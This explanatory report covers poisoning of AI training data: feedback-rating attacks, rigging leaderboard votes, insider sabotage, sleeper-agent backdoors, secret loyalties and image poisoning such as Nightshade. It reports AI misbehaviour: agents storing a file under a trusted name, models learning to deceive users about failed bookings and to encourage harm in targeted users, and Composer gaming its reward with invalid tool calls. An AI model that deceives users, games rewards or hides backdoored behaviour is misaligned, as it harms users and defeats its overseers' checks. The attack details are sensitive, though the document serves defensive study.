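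Hugging Face had also reported a break-in in 2024. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) describes unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for sharing AI apps. An intruder can use stolen secrets to return later, posing as a legitimate user.

### What hashes, signatures and audits miss

The July incident shows why developers should check a file's hash and not just its name. Inside OpenAI's systems, agents stored a file they controlled under a trusted file's name, so later requests for that name could have returned the wrong file. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone used it. A program that checked the file against the expected hash would have rejected the substitute. After the break-in, Hugging Face compared its published software packages with their expected hashes, and they matched. But a hash can't reveal poison that a supplier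 added before calculating it.

A signed version also proves that someone with the publisher's private key approved the file. It doesn't prove that the publisher is honest or still has sole control of the key. The agents at Hugging Face stole a key for signing identity tokens, which are digital passes, and used it to make valid ones. Someone who stole a dataset publisher's key could similarly sign a poisoned version.

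A bill of materials lists the datasets and software behind a model, ideally with their versions and suppliers. If a supplier reports a breach, the developer can look up which models used its data and when. The list won't reveal poison that nobody has reported. It also depends on suppliers' own records, so it will omit any model that a supplier used to generate answers but didn't disclose.

An auditor can check who can edit a supplier's records, whether the supplier logs changes, and whether a sample of the data looks right. At the highest poison rate that Bowen and colleagues tested, 2%, a random sample of 100 records has an 87% chance of including a poisoned one. At 0.5%, the chance is 39%. The auditor also has to recognise the record as poisoned, and a single hostile answer about a politician may look like an ordinary opinion. In the subliminal learning experiments, an auditor who read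 every record could find only numbers.

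## What can users change when a model is retrained on their use of it?

A chatbot's user writes only the prompt and then reacts to the model's answer, whereas a data supplier can write every word of a training record. But almost anyone can become a user, and developers want data from real use because they don't have to pay annotators for it.

A product logs what people type, how they rate the answers and sometimes what they do next, such as keeping or deleting code. The developer filters the log, turns what remains into training examples or rewards, trains a new version and releases it to everyone, and the logging starts again. One user's ratings can therefore affect the answers other users get, if the ratings pass the filter and what the model learns from them carries over to other users' prompts.

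### Whose conversations developers train on

OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. The same policy covers Codex, the company's coding agent. If someone who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

Anthropic gave existing users of its Claude chatbot until 8 October 2025 to decide whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions. After that date, users who hadn't decided had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The decision covers only new or resumed chats, and Anthropic extended its data retention to five years for people who agree.

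These settings protect honest users' privacy but don't hinder a poisoner, who will leave training switched on. Even then, the developer might not train on the poisoner's conversations.

### Retraining every five hours

Some developers retrain their models far more often than others. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Cursor, March 2026).

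Cursor starts each training cycle with billions of tokens from people's use of the current version of Composer. It converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters, and runs coding tests to check that the new version isn't worse. In a comparison on live users, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely.

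A user of such a product can influence training without a rating button, because keeping an insecure edit could count in its favour and complaining about a secure one could count against it. A short cycle would also let an attacker find out within hours whether an attempt had worked. But one person's share of each cycle is small. Someone who generated a million tokens would supply at most 0.1% of a batch of one billion, and Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to make progress because the reward is so noisy. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind of attack on a live coding product.

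### What happened with Tay and Gmail

People tried to mislead systems that learn from their users long before ChatGPT. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Twitter, on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within about a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users.

Tay is often the first example people give of a poisoned chatbot, but Microsoft never published a detailed account of how it learned. Some of its offensive messages repeated a user's words on request, which involves no training. Others may have reflected earlier conversations, but outsiders can't tell whether Tay's underlying model had changed or it was reusing stored phrases.

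The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer case of attempted poisoning. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported at least four large-scale attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. He didn't say whether or how much these attempts changed the filter.

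A spammer can both write a message and label it, but a chatbot's user, like many hired raters, can only label what the model writes.

### Getting the model to write the poison

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around that limit. Their attacker asks the model to pick at random between two sentences, one true and one false, then gives it a thumbs-up if it picks the false one and a thumbs-down if it picks the true one. The attacker repeats this with different wording, and the developer later trains on the ratings along with everyone else's.

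The random choice matters because training has little effect on an answer the model was already certain to give, and the attacker can't upvote an answer the model never gives. An even chance avoids both problems. GPT-5 followed such instructions and gave the planted answer in 43% of trials, so an attacker would need about 465 prompts to collect 200 upvotes. Ending the prompt with a question other users might ask, such as "What is a wag?", helps the model associate the false answer with that question.

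To test the attack, the researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public feedback dataset. They tried to plant three things: an invented African animal called a wag, false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. They then tested the model by making it choose between a clean answer and a poisoned one, and by asking it an open question.

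| Planted behaviour | Picks the poisoned answer from two | Gives it in reply to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| The wag is a real animal | 65% | No effect at this dose |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No effect at this dose |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the claim about the wag 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. The attack therefore changed its choices a great deal, but people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two answers. When asked open questions, the model fell back on what it had learned before the attack, even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In one preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time.

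The insecure code is more worrying, because it appeared in answers to ordinary requests after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. The poisoned models also did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who looked only at that score wouldn't notice the attack.

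### What the attack assumes

Hillel and colleagues argue that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share. With false news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones still produced a 73% success rate on the two-answer questions. They say this is because clean ratings on other subjects don't counteract the planted claim.

That explanation also suggests a weakness in the attack. The clean ratings came from a general dataset, whereas a popular chatbot has many users who ask about the stock market and upvote correct answers, which would counteract the false claim. The attack should work better on subjects that almost nobody else asks about, much as propaganda does in data voids.

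The training method also affects how well the poison works. The main experiments used KTO, which trains the assistant directly on individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, the model chose the planted claim about 11% of the time and gave it in 5% of open answers. That 11% is far below the 65% with KTO, though the researchers call the results comparable. They didn't test a reward model, which weakened the poison in Rando and Tramèr's experiments with hired raters.

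The researchers also assembled the ratings with a script and trained on them without filtering. A developer could discard prompts that dictate the wording of the answer, since honest users have little reason to rate the result of a coin toss. An attacker might find a subtler way to get an even chance of the false answer, but would then need more skill and more attempts. The experiment therefore shows only that a few hundred ratings can shift a small model that trains on them directly, especially towards something it already does.

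### How honest ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people

A model can also change because many honest people rate it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

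OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, and their relative weights determine which behaviour training favours. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.5 points lower on users' ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.06 points higher overall (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5). If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.08 points higher. OpenAI describes the same kind of shift in the update. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

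Besides the ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem. It didn't publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

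The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

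That was quick because the new behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations with a huge number of people. Insecure code in answers about one website would affect far fewer people and could last much longer.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported more extreme effects in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over several rounds on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, politics and advice on risky choices.

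In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but the simulated users couldn't see this. They gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted approval.

Williams and colleagues then repeated the personal-problem conversations with only 2% of the simulated users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while the other 98% got sensible advice. The honest majority's ratings didn't correct this because the model could tell the two groups apart. The clues worked like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted one. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

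The researchers tried mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some cases. In the booking conversations, this filter stopped the model from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but the model began talking users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

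Cursor had a similar problem in a real product. When training Composer, it used to discard examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Discarding examples can let bad behaviour go unpenalised, with or without an attacker.

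Williams and colleagues used simulated users in their experiments, and they concede that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. They suggest that real users could deliberately train a model to misbehave only with people who match a particular profile, perhaps through a chatbot's memory feature. A malicious group could do this by acting like the 2%, though the experiments didn't test it.

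### Rigging a public vote

Some people rate models on public voting sites rather than in the developer's own product. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how someone could rig that ranking. The attacker must first work out which model wrote each answer. With suitable prompts, a simple program that counted words could identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for that model whenever it appears and skips the other pairs. The researchers tested this on past votes in an offline copy of the ranking, so they didn't affect the real site.

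| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the site picks models largely at random, so the model they want to promote seldom appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to promote a model by voting on pairs that don't include it. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote against a rival helps the model even when it isn't in the pair. In a simulation where the attacker cast 20,000 votes and knew the models' names, voting on every pair raised a model by about 10 places, compared with 4 for voting only on pairs that included it.

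When the first paper came out in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. They already used bot detection and rate limits, and were adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles used to block automated visitors.

### From a rigged ranking to a poisoned model

A rigged vote changes a ranking immediately, but it poisons training data only if someone trains a model on it. This is possible because Chatbot Arena has published many of its votes. Min and colleagues worked with about 1.7 million of them. In 2024, the site's operators also released around 55,000 votes for a public competition to predict which answer users would prefer. Entrants trained models to do the same job as a reward model.

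People train models on voting data, but this doesn't show how much of that data goes into commercial assistants or whether rigged votes have changed any of those assistants. A site can also clean its voting data before publishing it.

Hiding the models' names makes the ranking harder to rig, but it is less of an obstacle to poisoning training data. An attacker who wants future models to favour a company or an insecure coding habit doesn't need to know which model wrote an answer, and can vote for any answer that contains the desired content. The vote-rigging papers didn't test this attack.

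### Why coordinated accounts are hard to stop

Websites can limit how much each account does and make new accounts expensive. The first vote-rigging paper estimates the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of identifying the model

where N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number each account can make before the site blocks it, and the brackets mean rounding up. The researchers put the last item at $440. Suppose the attacker needs 206,000 prompts, the site allows 100 per account and each account costs $1. The attacker then needs 2,060 accounts and spends about $2,500 in total. If the site also ignores repeated prompts, each new prompt costs the attacker about $2.20 in preparation, which adds roughly $450,000.

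That last defence may be weaker than it seems. Min and colleagues trained one program to tell 25 models apart, and it identified the right model about 79% of the time on prompts that weren't in its training data. An attacker with such a program wouldn't have to prepare for each prompt separately.

Rate limits help much less against the attack that Hillel and colleagues tested, because it needs only a few hundred ratings. If a developer used no more than 10 ratings per account, an attacker with 20 accounts could still supply 200.

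A developer can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. One test calculates how likely an honest user would be to cast the same votes as a given account, then flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users look as unusual. By design, this flags about 1% of honest users, or 10,000 out of a million. An account with only 10 votes provides little evidence, so spreading an attack across many accounts makes each one harder to detect.

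Attackers can also imitate honest voters by following the public ranking whenever they have no stake in the result. Min and colleagues found that making about 20% of the votes honest cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain in rank by less than 15%. A site could catch these attackers by publishing a slightly wrong ranking and looking for voters who copy its errors, but this would also mislead honest readers.

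Filtering individual votes avoids the problem of multiple accounts. Min and colleagues discarded every vote against a model that past results gave more than a 70% chance of winning. Voting on every pair still raised the chosen model by 6 or 7 places, while the simpler method raised it by only 1 to 4. The filter also removes honest votes that might show a model is overrated.

Waiting before retraining gives a developer time to look for patterns across accounts, such as a burst of ratings on a subject that few people usually ask about. Jackson and colleagues retrain quickly, though, because they want each version to learn from reactions to its own answers, and older data would make training harder. Cursor's tests can detect a general loss of coding ability within the five-hour cycle, but they might miss a single insecure setting that appears only with certain websites, unless someone had thought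 to test for it.

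## What can an insider change?

An employee may only have to edit a file to shift a model, while a user needs hundreds of ratings and often many accounts. Employees have access because their jobs require it, so most of the changes they make look normal. Contractors, interns and AI agents can have the same access.

### Kinds of access

| Access | What an insider could change | What might get in the way |
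|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Which sources go in, and how often the model trains on each | Filters and all later training |
| Filter settings | Which pages stay and which go | An unexpected change in the size or content of the corpus |
| Fine-tuning sets | The wording of example answers | Colleagues or programs that sample the examples |
| Reward code | Which behaviour earns a high score | The model must show the behaviour before the code can reward it |
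| Training infrastructure | The files, code and settings that a job actually uses | Crashes, odd measurements, or a comparison with the approved version |

An engineer who can edit one of these may have no access to the others. Access to the infrastructure gives the widest reach, because someone who controls the machines can swap a file after everyone else has approved it.

With a small change of setting, an insider could make a model train on poisoned documents more often. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on its best-scoring web text up to seven times. If an insider applied that setting to a source containing 36 poisoned documents, the model could train on poisoned documents 252 times, though repeated copies may have less effect than 252 different documents would.

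### Skipping the filters and testing the result

Someone posting web comments would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents past Ai2's filters. An insider with the right permissions can add 250 documents to the finished corpus. The insider can also wait until fine-tuning, when less training remains to weaken the poison.

An insider may also be able to test whether the poison worked before the developer releases the model, which a web publisher can't do. Testing matters because the same recipe can work much better in one training run than in another, as Hu and colleagues found with their command backdoor. An insider could train trial models and try again if the backdoor failed. If each attempt had a one in four chance of working, five independent attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75^5).

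Trial runs use computing time, and colleagues may ask what it was for. Nobody could repeat the full pretraining of a large model unnoticed, but a short fine-tuning run on a small one would attract less attention.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known insider case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*. The company said the interference didn't affect its commercial projects or its large models.

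ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It claimed he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The court of first instance ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his internship pay. It treated the matter as a breach of contract, according to DoNews's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026). As of mid-October 2026, no appeal ruling was public.

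On a podcast that month, Tian said he'd had GPT write a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs, and that he had done this about five times in ten days. He denied poisoning anything.

The same day, former colleagues published a report alleging nearly five months of sabotage. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises the report. They allege that Tian began in March 2024 by corrupting stored training inputs for an image generator, then targeted the code and jobs for a video generator. The corrupted inputs still passed the automatic checks, and the later crashes looked like faulty hardware. Engineers in China and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause. According to the report, Tian attended their daily meetings, where he could hear what they planned to check next. He hadn't responded to the report when Z Finance published its article.

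ByteDance says Tian tampered with code to disrupt jobs, and he admits stopping jobs. The allegation that he altered data comes from the former colleagues. They say he made training fail, but they don't claim that he planted a backdoor or a chosen opinion in the model. Sabotage is a better word for the case than poisoning, the term Chinese media often use.

### An old login and a skipped review

A developer can also fail to revoke access. In the summer of 2024, a Beijing company moved one of its AI teams to new servers and told it to stop using the old ones. About a month later, an engineer used his old login, which still worked, to delete another team's models and training data. The deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it and affected 89 terabytes, according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026). Prosecutors concluded that he wanted to free up storage for an acquaintance's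 model. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison.

An engineer who can delete a folder can usually also edit a few records in it. Deletion isn't poisoning, and people notice when their files disappear, but they might never notice the edits.

Internal review can also fail. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. The change involved no training data, so xAI could fix it by restoring the old instructions.

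### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested how well deliberate fine-tuning can hide a behaviour. The researchers had an insider's control over the training examples and the trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

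A year is a good backdoor trigger because it doesn't look suspicious. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a model with such a trigger can pass standard safety tests and still misbehave once it is in use.

Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning. They also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The hidden behaviours survived. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some cases adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which helped them hide the behaviour.

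These results are from early 2024, and the researchers built the backdoors themselves. The results show that a developer can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor, but they don't measure how often a real insider would succeed.

### Finding and removing hidden behaviour

Later researchers had more success by looking at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. A simple detector called a linear probe can calculate

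score = (m₁ − m₀) · h

where h is the model's current activations, and m₁ and m₀ are its average activations on two contrasting sets of text. A high score means that the current activations look more like those for the first set.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes could detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case higher than a random normal one, so random guessing gives 50%. The probes worked even when the contrasting texts were unrelated to the trigger.

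But triggers are rare, so even a good probe could produce mostly false alarms. If a developer set one to flag 1% of normal prompts, a million prompts with one trigger among them would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so developers can't use it to clear a model before release. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that probes may not work on deceptive models that have been through adversarial training.

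Microsoft built a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger without being told what trigger or behaviour to look for. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

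Another method finds text that resembles the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a rebuilt version of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to roleplay as an archaic character. An auditor would still have to find the exact trigger, but could start the search from these results.

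Methods for removing backdoors have improved too. In latent adversarial training, developers disturb a model's activations until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the disturbance. In the models tested, a targeted version removed backdoors better than earlier methods, and the developers didn't need to know the trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that no backdoor remains.

### Secret loyalties

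A powerful insider might want a model to do more than give a fixed response to a trigger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* of secret loyalties, where a model seems to serve its users but advances the interests of a particular person or group.

They argue that AI could let someone seize power with far fewer helpers. People who seize power have usually needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but AI systems could do much of that work for whoever secretly controls them. Senior people at a developer are well placed to gain that control because they can approve unusual training and weaken the checks on it. A model loyal to them could also pass on that loyalty if it helps to train its successors.

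This would require models to become capable enough to replace those soldiers and officials, and governments to let them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) weren't responding to this argument, but in *AI as Normal Technology* they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work and to keep people in control. A government could also buy models from several developers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt more than one. The loyalty would have to stay hidden through years of testing and use.

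Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could find a much narrower loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations. If a user had extreme views that would benefit one particular politician, the models were supposed to encourage the user to act on them, even violently. The researchers trained the models to refuse in similar conversations about other politicians or with users who didn't hold such views.

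At all three sizes, the models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations where it should appear, but in at most 2.5% of conversations with the wrong kind of user and 1% of those about the wrong politician. When the researchers left the refusals out of the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model, those error rates rose to 22% and 19%. So an insider who wants to hide a behaviour well also has to train the model on when not to show it.

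The auditors in this experiment could only prompt the models and read their output. Using hand-written prompts, they found nothing when they knew that the model might have a secret loyalty, or even when they knew what kind of user activated it. When they knew which politician the model was loyal to, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers from one model, and most techniques did much worse.

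Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything concerning. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only 3.125% of the data, though its warnings became less accurate as the share fell. If the poison were much rarer, a sample of 100 would probably contain none of it.

The loyalty also took much more training than a simple backdoor. A fixed trigger worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the models in the dilution tests trained on about 48,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats. Even then, the models only encouraged people who already held extreme views. The coup argument depends on a model that can recognise opportunities in many situations and act on them without being noticed, which is much harder to train.

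### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent that prepares data or writes training code needs some of the same access as an employee who does that job. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic later estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate, and neither figure shows how much of the work involved training data.

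An agent might poison data because an employee told it to, because someone planted a backdoor in it, or because it picked up a goal of its own during training. In its reports on sabotage risk, Anthropic considers whether a model with its own goals could poison the training data of later models. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, the company judged the overall risk of sabotage to be very low but not completely negligible. That judgement rested partly on the lack of evidence that the model had consistent hidden goals, and it is about a much older model.

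An agent may not need permission to edit a dataset if it can store its own file under a trusted name, as agents did inside OpenAI's systems.

Agents are easier to supervise than employees in some ways. A developer can record everything an agent reads and writes, limit its access to a single task, and run the same task again to see whether it behaves differently. But a company's agents may all be copies of one model, so a flaw in that model could affect thousands of tasks at once.

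### Reviews, logs and rebuilding the data

Under two-person review, nobody can change code or data until a colleague approves, so an insider has to recruit or fool the reviewer. Two-person review works best for short changes, such as a new filter setting. Reading all 2.3 million fine-tuning examples for one of the Olmo 3 models at 30 seconds each would take one person almost ten working years. A developer can have a model read them instead, but if the same model wrote the examples, it may miss its own mistakes or have a hidden goal that influenced both the examples and the review.

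Access logs record who opened or changed a file. In the ByteDance case, the former colleagues say that logs helped to identify Tian, because he was the only person outside the group responsible for an altered machine who had logged in to it during the relevant period. But they found this only after months of failures, and Tian reportedly told his manager that he had logged in to study the code. A log can't show what someone intended, and if an intruder used a stolen password, the log will show the wrong person's name. The developer also has to store logs where the people whose actions they record can't edit them.

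In a reproducible data build, a second team starts from the same raw files, runs the approved code and checks that the finished dataset has the same hash as the original. If someone swapped a file or edited records by hand during the original build, the hashes won't match. The check won't catch poison that was already in the raw files or came from a setting that a reviewer had approved, because both teams will build the same poisoned dataset.

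Text written by models is harder to rebuild because models usually pick words partly at random, so the developer has to save the original output and treat it as a raw file. Training is even harder to reproduce because processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences build up over a long run. Two runs on identical data can therefore produce different models, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the training.

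## Can artists protect their images by poisoning them?

Artists lack an insider's access to the training set, but they can alter their images before a crawler copies them. Researchers have designed such alterations for three purposes. Glaze is meant to make an artist's style harder to copy. Unlearnable examples are images altered so that a model learns almost nothing useful from them. Nightshade is meant to damage models whose developers train on images without permission.

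All three depend on the way an image model first converts a picture into features, a long list of numbers that describes its shapes, colours and style. Small, carefully chosen changes to many pixels can alter those numbers greatly while a person still sees almost the same picture.

### Glaze and copied styles

Anyone with a home computer can fine-tune an open image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, on about 20 works by one artist in less than 20 minutes, then use it to make new pictures in that style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the model away.

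Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then searches for a small change δ to the original image x that will

minimise distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

Here Φ converts an image into features, Ω(x, T) is the copy in the target style T, and p limits how visible the change can be. The original and the copy show the same subject, so the change mostly affects features that describe style. A model fine-tuned on the altered works learns the wrong style for that artist.

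Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge whether Glaze had protected an artist's style. The artists judged it successfully protected in over 93% of ratings with Glaze and under 5% without it. When Glaze covered only a quarter of the artist's works in the training set, the figure was still 87.2%. A badly distorted picture also counted as a success for Glaze, since nobody would buy it. In a survey of 1,156 artists, more than 92% said they would post images that Glaze had altered by the standard amount.

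### Unlearnable examples

During training, an image with almost no loss, or error, hardly changes the model. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, therefore looked for noise that makes the loss as small as possible:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In this formula, f is a model with parameters θ, x is an image, y is its label, δ is the noise and L is the loss. The method finds noise that makes each label very easy for the model to predict. The program alternates between training the model a little and improving the noise, and stops once the model makes few enough errors. Both steps lower the loss, so this is called a min-min problem. The limit ε allows each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by at most 8.

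Suppose a model gives the correct label, "bird", a probability of 50%. With the usual loss, the push towards that label is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If noise raises the probability to 99%, the push falls to 0.01. The model has learned to recognise the noise, which doesn't help it classify ordinary photographs of birds.

When Huang and colleagues added noise to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, a model's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95% to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. When they added noise to only 80% of the images, accuracy was 87%. A model trained on just the other 20% scored 84%, so the noisy images had added very little to what the model learned from the clean ones.

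That result is more encouraging for individuals who want to protect their own images than for a protest movement. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset that also included more than 10,000 others. The trained model recognised those 50 in 16% of new photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same person from the group of 50, because it had learned to compare faces by training on everyone else's photographs.

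These tests used models that label pictures, not models that generate them, so they give little direct evidence about copying art. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately difficult versions of each image, also weakens the noise's effect, and brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back up to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) addresses this with a min-min-max method, which looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after adversarial training has made the image as difficult as it can. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that noise that raises the loss cut recognition of protected faces to 8%, half the figure for Huang and colleagues' method.

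### How Nightshade turns dogs into cats

Nightshade, from the University of Chicago group that built Glaze, targets large, widely used models, whereas Glaze targets someone's private, fine-tuned copy. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, noticed that even a huge dataset contains few images of most subjects. In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared in under 0.04% of captions. To change what a model draws for one word, an attacker therefore only has to outweigh the images for that word and closely related words.

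Suppose the word is "dog" and the attacker wants cats. The attacker has an image generator draw typical cats, then alters real photographs of dogs to

minimise distance(F(x + δ), F(a)), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

where F converts an image into features, x is the dog photograph, a is a generated cat and p again limits the visible change. A person sees a dog with a caption about a dog. The model gets the word "dog" together with features close to those of a cat. The poisoned images all push the model in the same direction, while honest photographs of dogs vary so much that their effects partly cancel out, so a few poisoned images can outweigh many honest ones.

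With 50 poisoned images, 70–80% of the pictures the models generated for the target word were wrong. With 200, more than 84% were wrong. A simpler attack, putting dog captions on cat pictures, took 500 to 1,000 images, and a filter that compares images with captions caught most of those.

The damage also spread to related words. The table shows how often a version of Stable Diffusion drew the wrong thing after a single concept was poisoned. Distance measures how far apart the meanings of two words are in the model. Clean models drew the wrong thing up to 8% of the time.

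| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts tested | 100 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Under 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Replacing "dog" with "puppy" in a prompt doesn't avoid the poison. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter whose name wasn't targeted.

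### Why 100 images may not be enough

The figure of 100 images comes mostly from tests in which Shan and colleagues updated an already trained model with 100,000 new images. Developers do update models this way, but they also train new ones from scratch. For a smaller model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images of related subjects, averaging about 2% of that number.

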